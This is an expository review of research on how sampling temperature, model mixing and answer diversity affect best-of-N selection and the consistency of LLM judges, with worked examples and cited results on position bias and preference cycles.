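A higher temperature can improve the best answer in a pool when the generator's most likely answer is wrong. The usual measure of the best answer is pass@K, the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Pass@K assumes that the judge always recognizes a correct answer, so it is an upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four open-weight models on coding, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2, and graded them automatically.

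As the temperature rose, the success rate on nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If the greedy answer was right, the rate started at 100 per cent and fell. If it was wrong, the rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell.

Because the peak comes at different temperatures for different questions, a mixture of temperatures might find more correct answers. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) had earlier drawn 1,024 answers per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, and found substantial benefits from dividing the samples evenly among temperatures. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible division, which beat every fixed temperature by about 10 per cent for at least some values of K. But most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each K.

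Dividing a fixed number of samples between two temperatures leaves fewer at each, which can lower the chance of solving a question. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures. Each has a success rate of 10 per cent at its own best temperature, almost zero at the other's, and 6 per cent at a temperature in between. Taking ten samples at each of the two best temperatures gives a 65 per cent chance of at least one correct answer to each question (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Taking all twenty at the middle temperature gives a 71 per cent chance (1 − 0.94²⁰). Dividing the samples helps only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than about twice the rate at the middle one.

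The other reason is that few questions affect the choice of temperature. With ten samples, a generator will almost always solve a question that it gets right half the time, and almost never solve one that it gets right once in 10,000 attempts. Temperature matters mainly for questions that it gets right about once in ten attempts, and the same temperatures tend to work well for questions of similar difficulty. A developer can therefore tune one temperature to the number of samples without knowing exactly how hard the questions will be.

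When an imperfect judge picks the answer, the best temperature is probably lower than the one that maximizes pass@K. Pass@K counts a pool with one correct answer and nine wrong ones as a success, but a judge still has to find the correct one.

### Why models give few distinct answers

Many chat models give similar answers even when they sample at random. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, is a likely cause. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the training procedure rewards high-scoring answers and penalizes departures from the original model. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is proportional to:

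original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one earns a reward 1 point higher. With a β of 0.5, it becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other, or 88 per cent against 12. A mild but consistent preference can thus almost eliminate an acceptable alternative.

Temperature can only partly reverse this. If the two answers diverge at a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the ratio of their probabilities from 7.4 to 2.7. But it also flattens the distribution at every other token, including those where the alternatives are mistakes.

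Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, sampled 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions at a temperature of 0.6 and used a classifier to group functionally equivalent answers. Qwen3-8B produced about four distinct answers per question. The experiment didn't include the same model before post-training, so it can't show how much post-training narrowed the answers.

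### Adding variety without adding failures

Xu and Zhang got more distinct answers from a model by changing the language it reasoned in. They started its reasoning with a short phrase in the chosen language, then made it give the final answer in English. When Qwen3-8B reasoned only in English, 28.6 per cent of its answers were distinct. Reasoning in one other language raised this to 36.0 per cent on average, and using a different language for each of the 15 answers to a question raised it to 43.7 per cent. Mixing languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much variety as using English at a temperature of 2.

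The average quality score that GPT-4o-mini gave each of four models fell by only 1.0 to 2.2 points out of 100 when the model reasoned in one language other than English. But the questions had no single right answer, so the extra variety was mostly in content and may not have widened the spread in quality.

Troshin and colleagues instead use a high temperature only where the risk to accuracy is low. They define sampling risk as the expected loss of accuracy from sampling the next token instead of taking the most likely one, with the rest of the answer generated greedily in both cases. A small classifier predicts this risk from the generator's internal state. The generator takes the most likely token where the predicted risk is high and samples with min-p elsewhere.

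The test of this "selective sampling" used Llama 3.1 8B to sample 25 answers to each problem in three sets of mathematics problems. Compared with min-p alone, the method raised a combined measure of accuracy and variety from 0.38 to 0.42 on one set, from 0.40 to 0.47 on another and from 0.25 to 0.30 on the third. The advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and larger above that.

Much of this extra variety may be in wording, because the measure counts distinct sequences of words among correct answers. The classifier also learns only from problems that the generator solves with greedy decoding, so it helps preserve correct answers rather than find new ones. A pool sampled this way should contain better answers on average, but if fewer of them fail, the answers may differ less in quality and the judge's pairwise accuracy may be lower.

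Some developers can't use these methods, because some commercial services fix the temperature of their reasoning models, and changing the language of thought this way requires controlling how the model's reasoning starts. Developers without this control can still vary the prompt or sample from several models, whose answers may differ in ways that one model's don't.

### Does a judge choose better at a higher temperature?

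Several experiments have measured how the generator's temperature affects the accuracy of the selected answers. *CarBoN* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.2 1B on 500 competition mathematics problems, with pools of up to 64 answers and temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6. Lower temperatures gave higher accuracy at every pool size, and accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6. But at very low temperatures, enlarging the pool barely helped because the answers were too similar.

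Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, used reward models to choose among answers to the same 500 problems. The accuracy of the chosen answers fell steadily as the temperature rose. Yet for Qwen2.5-3B, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool and the accuracy of a majority vote both held steady up to a temperature of about 0.9. Up to that temperature, the reward model chose correct answers less often even though the pool still contained them.

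Li and colleagues attribute this to rare mistakes. Higher temperatures produced more wrong answers that appeared only a few times in the pool, and the wrong answers that the reward model scored highest were usually of this kind. They suggest that the model's training data contained few similar answers. A fluent solution with an unusual error widens the quality spread but is harder to reject than gibberish.

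Best-of-N accuracy can fall even if the reward model is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, because in a pool with more wrong answers, one of them is more likely to get the top score by chance. A reward model can also succeed when most of the answers are wrong. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) describes cases at temperatures of 0.7 and 1 in which few answers agreed but the reward model could pick out a rare correct one.

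Rank AUC would separate these explanations, because it doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, come closest to measuring it. They trained classifiers to predict from a generator's internal state whether its answer was correct. The classifiers' AUC rose with the generator's temperature on two sets of mathematics problems but fell on another. This AUC compares answers to different questions, so it partly measures how well the classifiers detect hard questions. The classifiers also use the generator's internal state, which an ordinary judge can't see.

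None of these experiments measures how accurately a prompted LLM judge ranks answers to the same question at different generator temperatures. No published test appears to exist, so the effect of temperature on pairwise accuracy is still a prediction from the signal-and-error model.

### The judge's own temperature

The judge also samples tokens, so it has its own temperature. Changing that temperature does not change the candidate pool and mainly affects how often the judge repeats its verdicts. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95 per cent of their verdicts at a temperature of 0 but as few as 70 per cent at a temperature of 1.

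The judge's accuracy changes much less. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges' scores for 150 items with the average scores of 12 people. On a 0-to-5 scale, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 lowered a measure of agreement from 0.76 to 0.74 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.81 to 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a judge score 30 responses for flattery, five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. But the correlation between the average of the five scores and the intended level of flattery was about 0.88 at every temperature. The test was easy because the responses were strongly flattering, neutral or the opposite of flattering.

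A low temperature can also make a poor judge look reliable. In *LifeSearch* (2026), judges checked research reports against 402 rubric items that people had already labelled. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict all three times on 94.5 per cent of items, which rose to 98.0 per cent when the temperature was lowered to 0. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning was even more consistent, at 99.0 per cent, but only 75.6 per cent of its verdicts were correct.

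A low temperature does not remove position bias either. Feng and colleagues ran two Qwen3 judges on both of their test sets at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. For each judge and test set, order-swap inconsistency varied by no more than about one percentage point across temperatures.

A higher temperature can help when a developer averages several scores from a judge. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a judge scored four responses to each prompt. Its accuracy with a single call was 71 to 73 per cent at every temperature, but averaging the scores from eight calls raised it to 77.1 per cent at a temperature of 0 and 81.5 per cent at a temperature of 1. Averaging can break more ties when the scores vary more. It helped even at a temperature of 0, probably because small numerical differences between runs changed some of the judge's outputs. Voting helped much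 less in *LifeSearch*, where a majority of three verdicts improved accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

The benefit can also depend on how the developer treats ties. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) combined votes from both orders of the answers. Lowering the temperature made a Qwen judge more consistent but produced more ties. Changing only the rule for ties shifted the estimated effect on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

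For example, suppose a judge compares two answers twice, once in each order. At temperature 1, it picks the correct answer 95 per cent of the time when that answer comes first and 40 per cent of the time when it comes second, so both votes go to the correct answer 38 per cent of the time and to the wrong one 3 per cent of the time. At temperature 0, the judge always picks whichever answer comes first, so the two votes always tie. If a coin toss settles ties, the judge is right 67.5 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 50 per cent at temperature 0. If the developer discards tied pairs instead, the judge never reaches a decision at temperature 0.

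## How mixing models changes the spread of answers

Developers can also vary a pool of answers by sampling from several models. Combining models of unequal strength can widen the spread in quality considerably, but equally strong models from different developers may write answers that look very different and are almost equally good.

### Variance within and between generators

When each generator supplies the same number of answers, the quality variance of a mixed pool is the sum of two parts:

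pool variance = average variance within each generator + variance of the generators' means

Suppose model A's two answers to a question are worth 6 and 8 points, and model B's are worth 3 and 5. Each answer lies 1 point from its own model's mean, so the variance within each model is 1. The models' means, 7 and 4, each lie 1.5 points from the mean of all four answers, so the variance between models is 1.5², or 2.25. The variance of the pooled answers is the sum of the two, 3.25, so their standard deviation is about 1.8 points, compared with 1 point for either model alone. If B's answers were also worth 6 and 8, the two means would be equal and the pooled answers would have a standard deviation of 1 point.

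The formula uses each model's mean score on a single question, so mixing two models with the same overall average can still widen the spread. Suppose A averages 8 points on law questions and 6 on chemistry questions, and B does the reverse. Both average 7 overall, but their means are 2 points apart on every question, which adds 1 to the variance.

Mixing can also narrow the spread. If one model's answers have an SD of 3 points, another's have an SD of 1, and their means are equal, a pool with half its answers from each model has an SD of 2.2. A developer who had been sampling only from the first model would get less variation in quality after switching to the mixed pool.

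### Three kinds of mixed pool

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 18 open-weight models and five commercial ones answer 200 open-ended questions from chatbot users. A reward model scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table groups some of these models into three pools for comparison. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

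| Pool | Models' average scores | SD of the averages | Longest average answer ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different strengths: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B | 5.0, 3.9, 3.3, 2.4 | 0.94 | 5.1 |
| Similar strength, different developers: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B, OLMo 2 32B | 4.2, 4.5, 4.3, 4.3 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| One developer, different sizes and versions: Llama 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B | 2.4, 3.3, 3.4, 4.2 | 0.64 | 1.2 |

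Suppose the quality of each model's answers to a question has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's errors have the same standard deviation. By the arctangent formula, the judge orders 75 per cent of pairs correctly in a single-model pool, about 80 per cent in the pool of models of different strengths, and about 78 per cent in the Llama pool.

In the pool of models of similar strength, mixing raises accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the judge also reacted to style, an effect with an SD of just 0.11 points would cancel this gain. A larger effect is quite possible, because average answer length varies almost threefold across these models and each has a recognisable style. Leading commercial models are only slightly further apart in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 5.0, 4.7 and 4.4, an SD of 0.24.

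These averages cover all 200 questions, so they hide any strengths a model has on particular ones. They also depend on the reward model's scoring, which may favor some styles.

Mixing models of different strengths makes the answers vary more in both content and quality, but some of the added variation in content comes from mistakes the strongest model wouldn't make. Adding weak models can therefore make ranking easier without providing a better answer to pick, much as adding gibberish does.

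Mixing different sizes of one model varies the quality of answers with less variation in style, at least in the Llama pool. Other families are less uniform. For example, the largest Gemma model's answers were on average more than twice as long as the 4B version's. Models from one developer also tend to share content, including errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 open models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they were 6.6 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong option if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more likely if they had the same architecture, after allowing for accuracy and other features.

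### Does the best model depend on the question?

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know which model gives the most varied set of good answers. They measured this with diversity coverage, which is calculated from 50 of a model's answers. A classifier removes any answer that means the same as an earlier one, and the quality scores of the rest are added up. The coverage is this sum divided by 500, the total for 50 different answers worth 10 points each. Thirty distinct answers averaging 4 points have a coverage of 24 per cent, and so do 20 distinct answers averaging 6.

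OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the highest coverage of any single model, at 23.8 per cent. It gave 42.6 distinct answers per question, with an average quality of 3.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher average quality, 5.0, but gave only 24.2 distinct answers per question, and its coverage was 20.8 per cent. Picking the best of the 18 open models separately for each question raised coverage to 33.0 per cent.

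That figure probably overstates how much the models specialize, because the highest of 18 noisy scores is partly luck. If all 18 models were equally good and chance alone gave their scores an SD of 3 percentage points, the best score would still be about 5.5 points above the average. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) addresses how to separate real specialization from sampling noise.

Liu and colleagues also trained a router, a small classifier that picks a model before any model has answered, so it can't benefit from lucky scores in the same way. On new questions it reached 26.3 per cent, about a quarter of the way from the best single model's score to the score from choosing the best model for each question. Some specialization is therefore real and predictable, and a better router might find more.

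These results come from prompts that asked a model to list every answer it could think of, but pools for ranking usually contain answers written one at a time. When the prompt asked for a single answer, coverage was 18.5 per cent for the best single model, 25.6 per cent for the best model per question and 19.1 per cent for a router trained on that prompt. Using the model that had produced the best list for each question gave only 14.7 per cent. The best model therefore depends on whether the prompt asks for one answer or a list, as well as on the question.

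### How similar are answers from different models?

Answers from different developers' models can be surprisingly alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

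The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Those similarities are well above the figure of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas. For example, an answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief can score above 0.7.

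Counting ideas avoids this problem and still shows strong concentration in some cases. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. It was a river in 90.2 per cent of the original models' answers and 80.5 per cent of answers from 15 mostly newer models. But time was an unusually narrow topic. The most common idea accounted for 68 per cent of a sample of metaphors about time, but only 23 per cent of those about nature. No matching set of human answers exists, so nobody knows whether people would vary more.

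Shared errors matter more to a judge than shared metaphors, because answers that are all wrong in the same way don't differ in quality. In a second dataset, with 71 models and four options per question, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

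Random choice is a weak comparison, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Still, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. No mix of those models' answers would have included a right answer to these questions for a judge to pick. Newer models may answer many of them correctly, but they may also share errors of their own.

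Numerical forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If two models' errors were equally large, that correlation would typically put their forecasts about half as far apart as independent errors would. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to other research the paper cites.

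The judge may share these errors too. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' answers, the marks overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the marking model's own.

### Mixing compared with resampling one model

Answers from different models can differ more than repeated answers from one model, even if the different models' answers are far from independent. A developer deciding whether to mix models needs to know whether this is true of those models.

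The variance formula also applies to embeddings, with distance in place of quality. For metaphors on 12 topics, Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average variance of 0.191 within individual models and 0.341 in the combined pool of 15 models. Differences between the models' average embeddings therefore accounted for 0.150, or 44 per cent of the total. These figures imply an average similarity of about 0.65 between answers from different models, compared with 0.805 between answers from the same model. Mixing added variety, but embeddings can't show how much of it was in content rather than style.

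Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, compared pools of 12 answers from one model with mixed pools of three answers from each of four small open models. The models came from different developers, and the 1,619 questions covered law, science, medicine, logic and story comprehension. Solutions in the mixed pools shared 28.5 per cent of their reasoning steps, compared with 36.9 per cent in single-model pools. The mixed pools contained at least one correct answer to 93.6 per cent of the questions, compared with 83.4 to 87.0 per cent for single-model pools.

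Some of those correct answers were probably lucky, since many of the questions had only two or three options. Mixing models improved majority voting only slightly, from 68.3 per cent of questions right with the best single-model pool to 68.9 per cent with the mixed pool. The extra correct answers were often in the minority, so using them requires a judge that can recognize them.

Mixing probably helps most when models fail on different questions. If model A is right only on one question and model B only on another, a pool of both contains a right and a wrong answer for each question, even though the models are equally accurate. If both fail on the same questions, the mixed pool has no more spread in quality than a single-model pool. Average accuracy can be the same in both cases, so a developer needs to compare the models' results question by question.

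### Why measures of diversity don't measure quality spread

The simplest embedding measure of spread is the average distance between pairs of answers, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, point out that a few widely separated clusters can score well on it. For example, a pool with two copies each of two answers whose similarity is 0 has an average distance of 0.67, the same as a pool of four different answers with a similarity of one third between every pair.

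An alternative to average distance is the determinant of the table of similarities, which measures the volume the embeddings span. It is 0 for the pool with duplicates and 0.59 for the pool of four different answers. In a test on travel recommendations, a model trained to increase average distance mostly recommended two cities, while one trained to increase the determinant recommended a much wider range.

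Counting distinct answers is easier to interpret, but requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Exact matching works for a dose or a multiple-choice option. For longer answers, Liu and colleagues used a classifier that agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 pairs. Format can also affect the count. Three Gemini models usually responded to the request for a metaphor about time by listing several, while the OpenAI models always gave one. Of the 37 distinct metaphors Schaeffer and colleagues found in the 15 models' answers, 26 appeared only in such lists.

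A judge can instead count the ideas or approaches in a pool, but its count may disagree with an embedding measure. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of dimensions along which the embeddings varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the new variety may have been in wording.

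None of these measures shows how much the answers differ in quality. For example, correcting the dose in an answer about apixaban barely changes its embedding and may not change its approach. Counting the distinct doses would detect the correction, but it wouldn't show which dose is right.

A diversity measure that includes correctness can still be a poor guide to how much a judge's choice matters. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each embedding by the answer's reward before calculating a volume, so wrong answers with a reward of zero add nothing. With the measure's scaling factor set to 1, four correct answers with unrelated embeddings score 2.77, four identical correct answers score 1.61, and one correct answer with three wrong ones scores 0.69. This order makes sense for training a model to find many correct solutions, but the lowest-scoring pool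 is the only one where a judge's choice affects whether the selected answer is right, because every answer in the other two is correct.

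## How consistently judges rank single-model and mixed pools

Judges contradict themselves much less often when they compare answers from models of unequal strength than when they compare several answers from one model. The most direct evidence comes from Feng and colleagues' two test sets, SAGE-Easy and SAGE-Hard, which use the same 650 questions from a benchmark for reward models and a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

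The six answers to each question in SAGE-Easy come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B, Claude 3 Haiku and two small Llama 3.2 models. In SAGE-Hard, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How SAGE measures consistency

Six answers make 15 pairs, and the judge compares each pair once in each order, giving 30 verdicts per question. A verdict can be a tie. The first measure is order-swap inconsistency, which here also counts pairs where the judge prefers an answer in one order and calls a tie in the other.

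The second measure is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to form a coherent ranking, with ties allowed. It also detects contradictions between pairs, such as the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A. If a cycle appears in both orders, repairing it takes two changes, because the verdict on one pair has to change in each order.

The two measures overlap heavily. When the verdicts on a pair conflict, at least one of them must change, so the second measure can't be lower than the number of inconsistent pairs. On SAGE-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25 per cent of pairs, or 3.75 of the 15, and scored 4.08 on the second measure. Contradictions between pairs therefore added only about 0.33 changes per question on SAGE-Hard, and about 0.01 on SAGE-Easy.

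### Results for thirteen judges

All 13 judges were less consistent on SAGE-Hard. The table gives the order-swap inconsistency of seven of them.

| Judge | SAGE-Easy | SAGE-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 |

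The average score across all 13 judges nearly tripled, from 0.147 to 0.413. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict and never called a tie would score 0.5, so the weakest judges on SAGE-Hard were no more consistent than random guessing.

An increase of this size can occur without the judge making larger errors. By Thurstone's formula, if a judge's scoring error has an SD of 1 point and is independent in the two orders, its verdicts conflict on about 15 per cent of pairs that are 2 points apart and 46 per cent of pairs that are half a point apart. Position bias also causes more conflicts when answers are close in quality. If a judge adds half a point to whichever answer comes first, swapping the order changes its verdict only when the answers are less than half a point apart.

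The increase varied by subject. GPT-5 Chat's inconsistency rose from 0.127 to 0.583 on questions that test whether an answer stays on topic, but only from 0.104 to 0.287 in mathematics. Claude 3 Haiku's inconsistency in mathematics fell from 0.367 to 0.292. Several math solutions from one model may all reach the same result, which makes it easy for the judge to call a tie each time, or some may be right and others wrong, which gives the judge a clear difference to find.

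Judges' scores also matched their direct comparisons less often in SAGE-Hard than in SAGE-Easy. Feng and colleagues had each judge score every answer twice, then compare answers directly, and checked whether it preferred the one with the higher average score. GPT-5 Chat's scores and comparisons matched for 77.7 per cent of pairs in SAGE-Easy and 41.5 per cent in SAGE-Hard. Tied scores may explain part of the drop.

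### Do the two sets differ in quality spread?

To check that the answers in SAGE-Hard were closer in quality, Feng and colleagues scored them all with a separate reward model. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the six scores by their mean. This ratio was generally much lower in SAGE-Hard.

This check is weak because a higher mean also lowers the ratio. With an SD of 1 point, the ratio is 0.2 if the mean is 5 and 0.125 if the mean is 8. SAGE-Easy includes answers from very small models, so its mean is probably lower. The reward model may also respond to style. But people found SAGE-Hard harder too. Twenty graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare a pair from SAGE-Hard and 7.3 minutes for one from SAGE-Easy.

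Feng and colleagues also tested whether the low consistency was peculiar to Gemini's writing. They built a second version of SAGE-Hard with answers from Qwen3-235B, a model of similar ability. The inconsistency of the judge they tested barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.386, so Gemini's style probably doesn't explain the result, at least for that judge. But both versions are single-model pools, so the test can't separate the effect of using one source from that of having answers of similar quality.

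### Strength and source

Unlike SAGE-Hard, SAGE-Easy uses answers from different models, and those models differ in strength. A judge could be consistent on SAGE-Easy because it recognises better answers, or because it recognises and favours the style of stronger models.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) provides some evidence for the second possibility. It examines pairs of answers to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. Judges were more accurate when the correct answer came from the stronger model, and the gap between the two models' abilities explained more than 78 per cent of the variation in the judges' accuracy. The paper suggests that stronger models write more convincingly. A judge swayed by this would choose the stronger model's answer in both orders, even when the weaker model was right.

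An experiment needs mixed pools of about equally strong models to separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of which model wrote the answer. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured how often a judge's preferences among three models' answers to the same instruction formed a cycle. In the comparison below, the models in each trio came from three different developers.

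With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preference cycles occurred on 3.98 per cent of instructions when the models were GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B and Mistral 7B, which are far apart in strength. The rate was 8.45 per cent for Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which are close in strength. Using three different models therefore didn't keep the judge's preferences consistent when the models were similarly strong. The same pattern appeared across trios drawn from all 20 models in the experiment.

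One weakness is that Xu and colleagues used the AlpacaEval leaderboard to measure the models' strength, and that leaderboard itself uses GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Models that are "close together" are therefore ones where this judge rarely preferred one decisively, so it might be expected to be inconsistent on them.

GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't detect the quality gaps between the models, and it produced cycles on 21 to 23 per cent of instructions however wide those gaps were. Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so this judge was close to guessing. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places.

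### Why preferences form cycles

A judge that gave each answer a fixed score and always preferred the higher-scoring one could never produce a cycle, even if its scores were wrong. Cycles mean that the judge's preferences depend partly on which answers are paired. Random errors and position bias can both cause cycles, and Xu and colleagues found more of them where position bias was stronger. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles when swapping the order of the answers changed none of the three preferences. The judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, such as preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity.

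For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the verdicts from both answer orders reduced cycles by 17 to 44 per cent compared with showing the answers in a random order. A checklist of criteria reduced them slightly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning weakened position bias but produced more cycles, and allowing ties increased both position bias and cycles.

Cycles matter less when the aim is to rank models. After averaging over all the instructions, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models. But many leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline, and the choice of baseline changed the ranking. When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, any two of the resulting rankings put only 61 per cent of models in the same place on average. Comparing every pair of models and fitting the Bradley–Terry model avoids the choice of baseline. It also slightly raised the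 correlation with a ranking based on human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964.

### Same-model pairs with a right and a wrong answer

Answers from one model can also differ greatly in quality. JudgeBench, a 2024 test set, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences between two models' styles. In early results, strong models did little better than chance.

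Norman and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with newer judges. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched the correct labels on 66.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 96.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

They also compared order-swap inconsistency on JudgeBench and MT-Bench, an older test set in which the paired answers come from different models. The median across 16 judges was 0.17 on JudgeBench and 0.09 on MT-Bench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.253 and 0.077. This resembles the gap between the two SAGE sets, although JudgeBench's questions are also harder.

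Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with inconsistency about 42 per cent lower on JudgeBench. A likely reason is that these judges could usually tell which answer was right. A right answer is much better than a wrong one, but the two look similar to a judge that can't tell which is right. The effect of a single-model pool therefore depends partly on the judge's ability.

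Results on mixed pairs may also poorly predict a judge's results on same-model pairs. By chance-corrected agreement, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench's mixed pairs and 20th on JudgeBench's same-model pairs. Part of that drop may come from the labels, which record people's preferences in MT-Bench and correctness in JudgeBench.

### Earlier evidence on close pairs

In Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models, the reward model trained to judge helpfulness agreed less often with human annotators when they saw a smaller difference in quality between two answers. It agreed with them on 80.7 per cent of pairs when they called one answer "significantly better", 67.5 per cent for "better", 60.9 per cent for "slightly better" and 54.7 per cent when they rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

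Some of that decline probably comes from the annotators, whose choices are less reliable when two answers are close. Landesberg's later results for GPT-5 show the same pattern at higher accuracy.

Early measurements of position bias also used close pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) sampled two answers to each question from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.7 to make them similar. Every judge tested showed strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. These results come from single-model pairs, so they probably overstate the bias the same judges would show on answers of very different quality.

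Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the relationship between position bias and the quality gap on a larger scale, with 15 judges and about 40 generators. The bias was generally weaker when the gap was larger, though with many exceptions. Answer length had little effect. Most judges gave nearly the same verdict each time they saw a pair in the same order, even at a temperature of 1, so random variation can't explain most of the reversals that occurred when the order was swapped.

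Part of this relationship follows from how Shi and colleagues measured the gap. They had no independent quality scores, so they used the judges' own verdicts. A generator's win rate counted each consistent win as 1 and each inconsistent pair as half, and the quality gap was the distance of that rate from 50 per cent. Inconsistent verdicts therefore shrink the measured gap. Suppose a generator wins 80 per cent of the pairs on which a judge is consistent. If the judge is consistent on every pair, the gap is 30 percentage points. If it is consistent on only half of them, the win rate falls to 65 per cent and the gap to 15 points, even if the judge is comparing the same set of answers.

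SAGE avoids this problem by changing the answers and checking their quality with a separate model. Its results agree with the general pattern that Shi and colleagues found, but their data can't show how strong the relationship is.

Shi and colleagues also asked four judges to pick the best of three answers. GPT-4o picked the same winner in every order for 68 per cent of these sets, compared with 76 per cent of pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's consistency fell more, from 70 per cent for pairs to 34 per cent for sets of three. Part of the fall is expected because a judge choosing at random would pick the same winner in every order half the time with two answers, but only one time in nine with three.

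### Fixing the criteria

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question, a tendency they call "situational preference". To test this, they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for all 15 pairs. On SAGE-Hard, order-swap inconsistency fell by 16.1 per cent and the second measure by 11.0 per cent.

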